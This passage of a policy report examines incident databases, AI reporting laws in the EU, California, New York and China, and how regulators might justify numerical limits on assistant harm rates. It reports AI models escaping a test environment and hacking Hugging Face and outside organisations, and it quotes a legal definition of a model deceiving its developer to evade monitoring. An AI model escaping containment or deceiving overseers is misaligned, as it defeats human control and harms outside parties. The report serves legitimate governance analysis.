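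The databases also preserve evidence that might otherwise disappear or stay in local news. Researchers can reread the original reports, compare cases and check whether a supposedly new failure has happened before. Mengesha and colleagues use the entries as a lower bound on harm, which works only after someone has removed duplicates, near harms and false allegations.

Patterns in the entries can also prompt investigations. Atherton's analysis of fraud using fake videos contributed to a *Guardian* article on the subject in February 2026. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with the risks the companies involved disclosed to US investors. In half of the cases, the company did not disclose that type of risk either before the incident or in its next regular filing. The companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

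## Reporting duties and numerical limits in law

Public databases mostly contain incidents that the press noticed. Governments can require companies to report incidents, and the EU, California and New York have passed laws that do so for the most serious ones. Under these laws, a single event of a defined kind triggers the duty to report, regardless of how many conversations are harmless. A Chinese national standard instead sets the share of test questions a model should answer acceptably. A Californian law on companion chatbots requires a yearly count but sets no limit on it.

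### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually its developer, to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes the Act's definition of a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four outcomes. These are death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The list resembles the OECD's, but the word "serious" excludes most of an assistant's errors.

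The Act separately requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, its term for the most capable models, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, lists the deadlines that a voluntary code of practice sets for these reports.

| Outcome | High-risk systems (Article 73) | Most capable models (code of practice) |
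|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |

These are outer limits. Article 73 also requires a widespread infringement of people's rights to be reported to the authorities within two days. The code explicitly includes serious harm to mental health. It also asks for updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

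The Article 73 duty took effect on 2 August 2026, but it has little to apply to yet because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, postponed the rules that define high-risk systems. Under the amended Article 113, those rules apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring or credit scoring. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline gives 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. An ordinary assistant falls into neither category, so the relevant duty for ChatGPT or Claude is the one on the most capable models. That duty has applied since August 2025, and the EU has been able to enforce it since August 2026.

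DLA Piper notes that industry has criticised the definition's vague terms. The European Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 and took comments until 7 November 2025. Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance* lists some of the draft's examples of an incident or malfunction, including misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy and unexpected behaviour. None of these is reportable unless it leads to one of the four outcomes. Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026, but none appears to have been published so far.

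### Critical safety incidents in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first US state law aimed specifically at the most advanced models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. In it, the California Legislature defines a critical safety incident as any of four things:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
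- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have done one of the following: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user.

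New York's RAISE Act follows these definitions closely (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*) but sets a much shorter deadline.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who must report | Developers that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations | The same, except academic institutions |
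| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The reporting duty applies to developers regardless of revenue, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* points out for New York. California's fines, however, apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million a year. New York's fines were going to be much higher, at $10 million and $30 million in the original bill, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

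The 72-hour period starts once the developer has determined that a critical safety incident occurred, according to the governor's memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A company that investigates for three months and then reports within 72 hours of reaching its conclusion could be on time. The EU's rule on personal data breaches has a similar weakness.

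According to IRMI, an insurance publisher, the report gives the date, a plain description of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, and whether the developer was using the model internally. Illinois has since passed a comparable law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares it with the other two.

### Most harms fall below the triggers

Almost none of the incidents in the earlier sections would count as a critical safety incident. Lawyers who cited invented cases lost money and reputation, users whose chats appeared in Google lost privacy, and Grok praised Hitler, but none of this killed or physically injured anyone. Even the Tumbler Ridge shooting, with eight people killed and about 25 injured, is below the threshold of 50, and ChatGPT did none of the listed acts.

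The threshold also applies to each incident separately. If an assistant's wrong answers about medicines seriously injure one person a week, they injure 52 people in a year, but each injury is a separate incident, so the total is never compared with the threshold. Harms from assistants typically accumulate in this way.

The EU's definition is wider because a single death is enough and discrimination can qualify as an infringement of fundamental rights. It still excludes false answers that cause only small losses. Over-trust would qualify only if it led to serious harm to someone's health or another listed outcome, and someone connected that outcome with the assistant.

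In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This was the kind of event SB 53's supporters worried about, but the law did not cover it, which its author, Scott Wiener, calls a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). According to an analysis by the California Assembly, amendments to the bill restricted some categories of incident to those that actually result in harm. Companies therefore don't have to report every near miss, although near misses are often the best warning of a worse event.

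### Counting crisis referrals under SB 243

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, comes closer to everyday harm. The operator must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, which includes referring them to a crisis line. From 1 July 2027 it must also report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention every year. Epstein Becker Green's *Novel AI Laws Target Companion AI and Mental Health* lists the contents:

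- the number of crisis referrals the operator issued in the previous calendar year;
- its protocols for detecting, removing and responding to suicidal ideation;
- its protocols for stopping the chatbot from discussing suicidal ideation or actions with the user.

The office then has to post data from the reports on its website. The first reports should therefore cover 2026.

A higher count of referrals may be good news, as in this invented example.

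| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in which users express suicidal thoughts | 10,000 | 8,000 |
| Share the operator detects | 40% | 80% |
| Referrals reported | 4,000 | 6,400 |
| Conversations without a referral | 6,000 | 1,600 |

The published figure rises by 60%, although fewer users are suicidal and the number who get no referral falls by 73%. The count could also rise because the operator gained users, repeated the referral more often in each conversation or raised more false alarms. An operator that wanted a low figure could get one by detecting fewer cases. The law requires no denominator, so readers can't compare a small app with a large one.

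An earlier version of the bill would have produced more useful data. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, it included regular independent audits and two counts: how many times the operator detected suicidal ideation and how many times the chatbot itself brought up suicide. The second count comes much closer to measuring bad behaviour. A later version kept only the count of referrals. If operators had to publish both detections and referrals, outsiders could at least calculate how often a detected crisis led to a referral.

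It is also unclear which assistants the law covers. The analysis of the later version contrasts general-use models such as ChatGPT with products marketed as companions, such as Replika. But the enacted definition depends on whether a chatbot can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, which ChatGPT arguably can. Including ChatGPT would greatly increase the number of referrals counted. If it gave one referral a week to each of the 1.2 million users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, it would issue about 62 million a year worldwide.

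### China's pass rates

China's standard GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation, 2025), took effect on 1 November 2025 and applies to companies that offer generative AI to the public. It requires at least 90% of a model's sampled output to be free of 31 listed risks. These risks include eight kinds of political and other prohibited content, nine kinds of discrimination, commercial violations, invasion of privacy and danger to someone's physical or mental health. Over-trust is not on the list, although services suitable for minors must let guardians set limits to prevent addiction.

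An appendix describes how to test this. The tester builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions, updates it at least monthly, and draws at least 1,000 at random for people to check and at least 1,000 for software to check. The pass rate must reach 90% in both checks. Two further tests prevent a model from passing by refusing every question or none.

| Test | Minimum size of bank | Minimum sample | Required result |
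|---|---|---|---|
| Output free of the 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The standard is recommended rather than mandatory, as indicated by the "T" in its name and its catalogue entry. The 90% figure is in the main text, but the refusal rates, bank sizes and sampling rules are in an appendix labelled "for reference". Companies still have a strong reason to meet the standard, because it is meant to support the official filing and registration of AI services. Georgetown University's CSET, which published the English translation, considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are given the fierce competition among Chinese companies.

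### What a 90% pass rate means

The test estimates fairly precisely how a model would perform on the whole question bank. A model that would fail 11% of a 2,000-question bank has only about a 9% chance of passing on a random sample of 1,000. But somebody chose the bank's questions, and the standard does not require them to resemble what users ask.

We would need to know how common such questions are to convert the pass rate into a rate of harm in use. Suppose an assistant answers 100 million messages a day, fails on 10% of those that resemble the test questions, and never fails on the rest.

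| Share of real messages that resemble the test | Bad answers a day | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.001% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.00001% |

All three assistants get the same score. The true number could be lower, because the standard requires testing the model's raw output, and a filter may block some bad answers before users see them. It could also be higher, because the required tests use separate questions, and safeguards can weaken in long conversations.

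The pass rate also gives every failure the same weight. The question bank must have at least 50 questions on each political or discriminatory risk but only 20 on danger to health. In a bank of 2,000, a model could fail all 20 health questions, pass everything else and score about 99%. The test of refusals might not catch this, because its required topics are the political and discriminatory risks.

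A perfect result on health would not be very reassuring either. A sample of 1,000 questions from this bank would contain about ten of the 20 health questions. If those ten were a random sample of all possible health questions and the model passed them all, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate on health questions would be 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%.

Companies can also train a model on the test questions. The standard recommends using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then retesting it, but does not require different questions for the final test. A model that has learned the answers to 2,000 questions may do worse on 2,000 new ones, though the monthly updates should help.

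### One death under each law

In a hypothetical case, a 24-year-old man talks to an assistant about suicide for six weeks in January and February 2027. It refers him to a crisis line nine times but later helps him write a farewell note, and he kills himself. On 1 March his family sends the chats to the company, which trained the model and runs the assistant. The model is large enough to be covered by every law in the table, and the company has signed the EU's code. The table shows what would probably follow, depending on where he lived.

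| Law | Must the company report the death? | To whom and when |
|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | No, because a general assistant is not normally high-risk | |
| EU, most capable models | Probably, if the chats give reason to suspect that the model contributed | AI Office, by 11 March |
| California, SB 53 | Probably not, because one death is not a catastrophe and the developer did not lose control of the model | |
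| New York, RAISE Act | Probably not, for the same reasons | |
| California, SB 243 | No, but if the law covers the assistant, the nine referrals enter the count for 2027 | Office of Suicide Prevention, in the 2028 report |
| China, GB/T 45654-2025 | No, but the company must have rules and time limits for handling the family's complaint | |

Under SB 243, this conversation would appear only as nine referrals, just as it would if the referrals had worked. The family could sue if a breach of the law had caused the injury, and a court might then establish what happened. In China, other rules might require a report, but the death would not change the model's pass rate.

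The EU result depends on who made the model. If the man had used a companion app built on another company's model, the duty would fall on the model's provider, which might never see the chats or hear from the family. The app's operator would not have to report the death under either EU rule unless its app was high-risk. In every case, there would have been nothing to report if nobody had opened his chat history.

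### First disclosures

None of these laws has yet produced a published count of incidents, and the first counts are scheduled for 2027. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised totals every year from January 2027, but SB 53 exempts the individual reports from the state's public records law. A first total of zero would be consistent with everything described above, including the Hugging Face hack.

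The information available so far concerns individual cases. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) report in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face hack. They argue that the Act required this report but may not require one for similar incidents in future. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations, and that it is uncertain whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. By late November the Commission had questioned both companies (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

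California is meanwhile considering more than disclosure. In November 2026 the Governor of California's office announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight.

### Events or rates?

Reporting duties suit a government that doesn't yet know what to regulate. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) says that rules made too early may entrench ineffective policies, while waiting leaves people exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. A report can also describe how a failure happened, which a percentage can't, and a regulator can act on one death without knowing how many conversations caused no harm.

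This argument is weaker for assistants than for power stations. An explosion is hard to miss, but a company may never learn that a user acted on a bad answer, and it has a reason not to look for such cases. Lowering the reporting triggers would bring in more cases, but if every suspected harm were reportable, a regulator could receive thousands of ambiguous chats a week. The Carnegie report already lists the triage of incident information among California's difficult choices.

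A numerical limit applies before anyone is hurt, and it can cover frequent small harms that incident laws would not cover. Outsiders can also check whether a company meets it. Critics usually object that companies will optimise for the test and that whoever writes the questions decides what counts as harm. China's list illustrates the second problem, because it applies the same 90% limit to incitement to overthrow the socialist system as to danger to a person's health. However, a government could set numerical limits using a different list.

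A harder problem is that one overall limit permits any mixture of failures that adds up to 10%. A regulator could set separate limits for the most serious categories, but would need far more questions. For example, a model would have to pass about 300 independent questions about suicide without a failure to put the upper bound on its failure rate for that subject at 1%. That is 15 times the minimum number of questions that China's standard requires for all dangers to health. The regulator would also have to justify the 1% limit, and the Chinese standard gives no reason for accepting failures on 10% of its questions.

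## What harm rate could be justified

Regulators of factories and aircraft have had to justify numerical limits for decades. They have appealed to the risk each person faces, the severity of the failure, the dangers of the alternative, and the benefits of the activity. All four arguments can apply to AI assistants, but they lead to very different limits.

### A limit on the risk to each person

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain, starts from the idea that everyone has a right to some protection, however much others gain from a risky activity. HSE's 2001 document *Reducing risks, protecting people* divides risks into three regions by a person's chance of dying in a year.

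| Annual risk of death | Region | What HSE expects |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for workers or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Unacceptable | The activity changes or stops, apart from exceptional cases |
| Between those limits and 1 in a million | Tolerable | Whoever creates the risk keeps it as low as reasonably practicable |
| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable | Usually nothing more |

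In the middle region, a company must keep adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The limit is stricter for the public because the risk is imposed on them "in the wider interest of society". HSE defends the one-in-a-million boundary by comparing it with the background risk of death, which is about one in 100 a year averaged over a lifetime. It adds that people accept risks about as small as one in a million from gas and electricity. HSE is moving the framework to new web pages and does not intend to change its principles.

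These limits are too loose for a product with a billion users. If an assistant gave each user a one-in-a-million chance of dying each year, it would kill 1,000 people a year and still be in the broadly acceptable region. HSE recognises that small individual risks can add up to a total that society rejects. It therefore sets a second limit for major industrial sites, where an accident that kills 50 or more people should have no more than a 1 in 5,000 chance of happening in any year. The second limit wouldn't help either, because an assistant's victims would usually die one at a time.

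The average also hides differences in risk between users. Suppose all 1,000 deaths occur among a million users in crisis. Their risk is one in 1,000, ten times HSE's limit for the public, even though the average over all users looks very small. A limit on personal risk therefore makes sense for assistants only if the operator calculates that risk for the most vulnerable groups as well as for all users.

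HSE admits that its upper limits "rarely bite", because most industries do much better and public concern often matters more. For example, about one in 13,000 workers in farming, forestry and related industries died at work in 1999/2000. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government began licensing adventure activities, even though the risk of death had historically been low. Deaths of teenagers who had confided in a chatbot could easily provoke a similar response, regardless of the rate.

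### Rarer failures for worse outcomes

Aircraft regulators set a separate limit on system failures for each level of severity. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), gives the following upper limits.

| Severity | Possible effect | Highest probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Some discomfort for passengers | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
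| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

A scale like this prevents a reduction in small harms from hiding a rise in grave ones. Assistants A and B from the first section had the same average harm, but each would have to meet a limit for its own kind of failure.

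The one-in-a-billion figure goes back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators put the probability of a severe accident at about one in a million flight hours and estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of these accidents. That gave a target of one in 10 million for all such faults together. They assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic faults and divided the target equally among them, which gave one in a billion for each.

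An AI regulator could copy this method, but not the final number. At a billion conversations a day, a limit of one catastrophe per billion conversations would allow one every day. The FAA aims for a rate so low that no catastrophic failure is expected during the whole operating life of all aircraft of one type. An assistant that handled a billion conversations a day for three years would handle about 1.1 trillion in total, so the equivalent limit would be below one catastrophe per trillion conversations.

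Meeting the number is also not enough. The FAA requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however improbable, and it won't accept a calculated probability if experience indicates that the failure can happen. For an assistant, this would mean at least one separate safeguard behind the model, such as a filter that checks answers about overdoses. If the model gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 conversations, the filter misses one dangerous answer in 1,000, and the two fail independently, a dangerous answer reaches the user in only one conversation in 100 million. But a filter built on the same model might miss the same answers that the model gets wrong, and the true rate could then be close to one in 100,000.

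### Is the alternative worse?

Some developers justify a product's remaining harm by showing that people would otherwise use something more dangerous. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in five US metropolitan areas, publishes its crash rates next to those of human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. According to Waymo, they had 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. That works out at about three crashes instead of 58. Crashes with any reported injury were 82% less common.

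The comparison is fairly careful. Waymo takes its human benchmark from the same areas, gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and leaves out motorways. It raises the human figure for all injuries, because police never hear about roughly a third of injury crashes, but doesn't adjust the figure for serious injuries. Other researchers can repeat the calculation from public data. But none of the cities gets much snow, and the mileage data don't allow an adjustment for the time of day. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The improvement also varies by type of crash, with injury crashes at junctions 96% rarer but rear-end injury crashes only 48% rarer.

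Waymo doesn't yet report a separate result for deaths, because its cars haven't driven far enough for it to be statistically significant. If human drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million miles on these roads, they would average 2.7 over the 271.3 million miles Waymo has driven, with a 7% chance of having none. Even if Waymo's cars had no fatal crashes, the result would therefore fall just short of the usual 5% threshold for significance.

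Supporters of this approach argue that waiting for a perfect product leads to avoidable deaths. Waymo cites a model from RAND, a research organisation, in which releasing driverless cars that were only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. Waymo still uses a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is not unreasonable, to decide before release whether its cars are safe enough. It does not treat the comparison with human drivers as proof of that.

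It is harder to say what an assistant replaces. Someone who asks about the dose of a medicine might otherwise have asked a pharmacist, searched the web, guessed or gone without. The assistant could be worse than the pharmacist and better than the other three. Waymo has a milder version of this problem, because its benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers. Sober, attentive drivers would be a tougher standard, but nobody records how many miles they drive.

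A lower error rate can also produce more errors if people use the product far more than what it replaced. At 18% of the human injury rate, robotaxis would increase the number of injuries only if people rode in them for more than five times as many miles as they would otherwise have driven. The use of assistants could easily grow by more than that. Suppose someone used to ask a pharmacist two questions a year and now asks an assistant 50. If the assistant makes mistakes a fifth as often as the pharmacist, this person gets five times as many wrong answers. They may still be better off, because 48 of those questions used to go unanswered.

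### Counting the help that refusals prevent

A regulator could instead choose the limit that leaves people best off overall. To do this, it must count the good an assistant does, including the help people lose when the assistant refuses a harmless request. In the following invented example, an operator can choose between two settings for medical questions.

| Per year | Looser setting | Stricter setting |
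|---|---|---|
| Harmless questions refused | 2% | 20% |
| Deaths caused by bad answers | 12 | 4 |
| Deaths prevented by good answers | 60 | 49 |
| Net lives saved | 48 | 45 |

The looser setting saves three more lives overall than the stricter one, although it causes three times as many deaths. A limit of ten deaths a year would rule it out. If good answers prevented fewer than about 44 deaths under the looser setting, the stricter one would be better.

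Few operators could say whether the true figure was 30 or 60, because someone who saw a doctor in time has little reason to tell them, whereas a family may sue over a death. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how shipping regulators dealt with a similar problem. The regulators estimated how much benefit aviation produces for each death it risks, using airlines' revenue as the measure of benefit, and applied the same ratio to ships. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI, because many of its benefits, such as scientific advances or a free answer that sends someone to hospital in time, may not appear in a company's accounts.

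The looser setting also raises a moral objection, because the 12 people who die under it are not the 60 it saves and did not agree to the exchange. HSE points out that comparing only costs and benefits sets no upper limit on the risk to any one person. Its framework therefore excludes risks above a limit for each person and weighs costs against benefits below that limit. An operator could similarly choose the setting that saves the most lives, provided that no group of users faces more than a fixed level of risk.

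### Proposals for AI

Koessler and colleagues, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, distinguish between three kinds of threshold. A compute threshold is based on how much computation went into training a model, and a capability threshold is based on what the model can do. A risk threshold directly limits how much harm is acceptable. For example, it might bar a model from raising the probability of a cyberattack of a given size by more than a set number of percentage points.

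In principle they prefer risk thresholds, because the other two can restrict harmless models and miss dangerous ones. Setting a risk threshold in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide later that whatever risk it found is acceptable. But they consider estimates of the risk from advanced AI too unreliable to settle a decision. They therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. They think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to decide how much risk is acceptable.

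The paper covers threats such as biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure, for which there is little past data. The objection that estimates are unreliable is weaker for assistants' everyday failures, because an operator can count wrong answers in real conversations. It applies fully to deaths, which are rare and usually happen where the operator can't observe them.

A threshold also needs a baseline. Koessler and colleagues suggest measuring the harm a model adds in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. It is less clear whether the baseline should be a world without AI or one that already contains competitors' models. With the second baseline, if every company expected its competitors to release dangerous models, each could argue that its own model added little harm.

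At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, but they were allowed to define those thresholds by capabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) checked whether such policies give numbers. A framework based on what Google DeepMind calls "Critical Capability Levels" scored 0% on both measures of quantified risk tolerance, because it refers to "severe harm" without defining how severe or how likely that harm is.

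No major operator appears to have published a limit on its assistant's harm rate. OpenAI and Anthropic have published some of the rates they measured, but not a rate at which they would withdraw a model. Without such a limit, outsiders can see whether a rate rose or fell, but not whether the company considers it acceptable.

### Ten deaths a year

Suppose a regulator decides that an assistant with a billion conversations a day may cause at most ten deaths a year. The assistant holds 365 billion conversations a year, so the limit is

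10 ÷ 365 billion ≈ 2.7 deaths per 100 billion conversations

If the assistant has a billion users, the average user's risk is one in 100 million a year, a hundredth of the level that HSE regards as broadly acceptable.

The rule of three requires about 110 billion conversations without a death, or 110 days of traffic, to show with 95% confidence that the assistant meets the limit. This assumes that investigators detect every death. Even an assistant that meets the limit can easily fail this test.

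| True number of deaths per year | Average number in 110 days | Chance of a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 5% |
| 5 | 1.5 | 22% |
| 1 | 0.3 | 74% |
| 0.35 | 0.1 | 90% |

To have a 90% chance of passing, the assistant can cause no more than about one death every three years, which makes it nearly 30 times as safe as the limit requires.

The assumption about detection is also unrealistic. If investigators connect only one death in ten with the assistant, they need 1.1 trillion conversations, or three years of traffic. The operator will probably have replaced the model several times by then, and evidence about an old model may not apply to its successor. Testing before release isn't feasible either. Even with perfect detection, it would take about 110 billion conversations, 85,000 times as many as the roughly 1.3 million used in OpenAI's Deployment Simulation.

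Engineers had the same problem with aircraft software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system that should fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions. The first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years to appear with one copy running continuously, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

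They also considered whether testers could extrapolate from the rate at which they found and fixed bugs. For six experimental programs, finding the last bug that needed fixing would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years. They quote the software reliability researcher Littlewood, who concluded that even if a system were this reliable, "we could not assure ourselves of that achievement in an acceptable time".

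Butler and Finelli also argued that backup software does not solve the problem. Engineers can calculate a tiny failure rate for redundant hardware because separate parts wear out more or less independently. But separately written programs may contain similar mistakes, and showing that they fail independently would again take an impractical amount of testing. The same doubt applies to a filter that checks an assistant's answers.

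Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can be tested quickly. If a system handled one input a day and testers could check ten a second, the 1.14 million years would shrink to 1.32 years. With assistants, a billion conversations a day serve as tests run in parallel, which is why the calculation above gives 110 days instead of centuries. But the people in those tests are real users, and if the assistant is exactly at the limit, about three of them will die before the test is over.

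An operator can learn faster by counting more common events that sometimes lead to deaths. Suppose one in 1,000 conversations in which the assistant describes a suicide method to someone at risk ends in a death that would not otherwise have happened. Ten deaths a year then correspond to 10,000 such conversations, or about 27 a day. To show that these conversations are no more common than this, the operator would need to check about 110 million conversations and find none of them, which is less than three hours of traffic. But if the true figure were one in 100 rather than one in 1,000, an assistant that met the same limit could cause 100 deaths a year. Researchers would have to follow up serious cases to estimate the share that end in death, and update the estimate when the model or its users change.

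### Who or what caused the death?

A death counts against the limit only if someone judges that the person would have lived without the assistant. Koessler and colleagues take this "but-for" test from the law. It is especially hard to apply to suicide, because many of the people were already in danger before they used the assistant.

It is hard to tell from suicide statistics whether an assistant has caused deaths. Suppose a group of users would have 1,000 suicides a year without the assistant. That number would typically vary by about 30 in either direction by chance, so ten additional deaths would be undetectable in the total. The assistant might also prevent some suicides, so the total could fall even if the assistant caused ten.

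A limit can still be set when the causes of deaths are disputed, though it requires care. Courts and coroners regularly judge the causes of individual deaths from incomplete evidence. An independent panel could read the conversations and classify the assistant's contribution to each death as probable, possible or unlikely. Possible cases could count towards a warning, and only probable ones towards a limit that forces withdrawal. This would still miss deaths that nobody connected with a conversation.

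### A fixed total or a fixed rate

A limit of ten deaths a year treats operators of different sizes very differently from a limit of 2.7 deaths per 100 billion conversations.

| Conversations per day | Deaths allowed per year, fixed total | Deaths allowed per year, fixed rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 10 | 0.1 |
| 1 billion | 10 | 10 |
| 10 billion | 10 | 100 |

The fixed total would allow the smallest operator's assistant to be 1,000 times as dangerous per conversation as the largest operator's. It would also allow a company to double its allowance by splitting its assistant into two products. The fixed rate would allow an operator that grows tenfold to cause ten times as many deaths.

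HSE's rule for the tolerable region makes larger operators do more without giving them a lower limit. For example, a safeguard that costs $20 million a year and prevents half of the deaths an assistant causes would cost $400,000 per death prevented for an operator with 100 deaths a year, and $400 million for one with 0.1 deaths a year. A regulator could reasonably insist on the safeguard in the first case and not in the second. It could use the fixed rate as the upper limit for everyone, and treat a rising total number of deaths as a reason to demand more safeguards.

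### Moving the definition to meet the target

If an operator is about to exceed its limit, it can make the assistant safer or change what it counts. Suppose it attributes 12 deaths to the assistant under a definition that includes any help with planning a suicide. If it instead counts only cases in which the assistant actively encouraged the person, the number may drop to seven, even though the assistant is no safer. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies could use the uncertainty in risk estimates to get the result they want and make it look plausible.

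They suggest that regulators check the estimates, or require companies to use outside assessors. They also suggest splitting the estimate into steps and giving each step to a different assessor. In the suicide example, one group could estimate how often the assistant gives dangerous answers and another how often such answers lead to a death, so that neither group controls the final number. Operators could freeze the grader in advance for harms they can count directly, as OpenAI did for Deployment Simulation.

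These precautions wouldn't stop a determined company from hiding cases. But companies that publish rates without a limit also have an incentive to choose flattering definitions, and a written limit at least gives auditors something to check.

### Harms with no acceptable rate

Some people would reject any allowance for certain harms, such as an assistant encouraging a child to commit suicide. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) acknowledges that some people regard certain hazards as morally unacceptable whatever the costs and benefits. It has also kept a few outright bans, including one on 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen to which exposure is very hard to control, and one on certain lead glazes in pottery.

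However, HSE banned substances and processes, which a company can stop using, whereas an operator can't simply stop using a harmful outcome. No number of harmless conversations can prove that the harm rate is zero, and the operator could guarantee a rate of zero only by preventing the assistant from answering anyone. An absolute rule works better for things that the operator controls. For example, a regulator could forbid companies to offer romantic role-play to children, or to release a model without a separate safeguard for conversations about suicide.

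Even where a regulator allows a harm rate above zero, the operator need not treat individual cases as acceptable. It can investigate every death and fix the cause, as airlines are expected to do after a crash even when the risk of one was within the permitted limit.

### Warning levels and hard limits

A regulator can set several thresholds with different consequences. Koessler and colleagues suggest a lower threshold that could oblige a company to notify its board or regulator, or to run further tests, and a higher one for risks that are unacceptable under any circumstances. Reporting laws already contain simple versions of the lower threshold, such as the EU's duty to report a single death.

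For the assistant with a limit of ten deaths a year, suppose three deaths in a calendar month trigger an investigation and an eleventh death in a year triggers withdrawal. The table assumes that deaths occur independently and that investigators detect all of them.

| True average number of deaths per year | Chance of an investigation within a year | Chance of withdrawal within a year |
|---|---|---|
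| 5 | 10% | 1% |
| 10 | 48% | 42% |
| 20 | 96% | 99% |

An assistant whose average rate is exactly at the limit would be withdrawn in about two years out of five by chance. If the regulator raised the hard limit to avoid this, it would also tolerate more dangerous assistants. The two levels differ most in how soon they would be reached. If a faulty update raised the rate to ten deaths a month, the third death would come after about nine days on average and the eleventh after about 33.

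A false warning takes up some staff time, so it makes sense to set the warning level low and count doubtful cases. OpenAI has to balance missed cases against false alarms in a similar way when deciding whether to call the police, but an internal investigation does much less damage than a police visit. Withdrawing the assistant takes it away from everyone it helps, which justifies requiring stronger evidence and a higher harm rate before doing so.

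Withdrawal could mean going back to the previous model or suspending only the feature that caused the deaths, rather than switching the assistant off. The less users lose when an operator acts, the lower the hard limit can reasonably be. An operator that keeps an older, safer model ready could accept a stricter limit than one that can only shut down.
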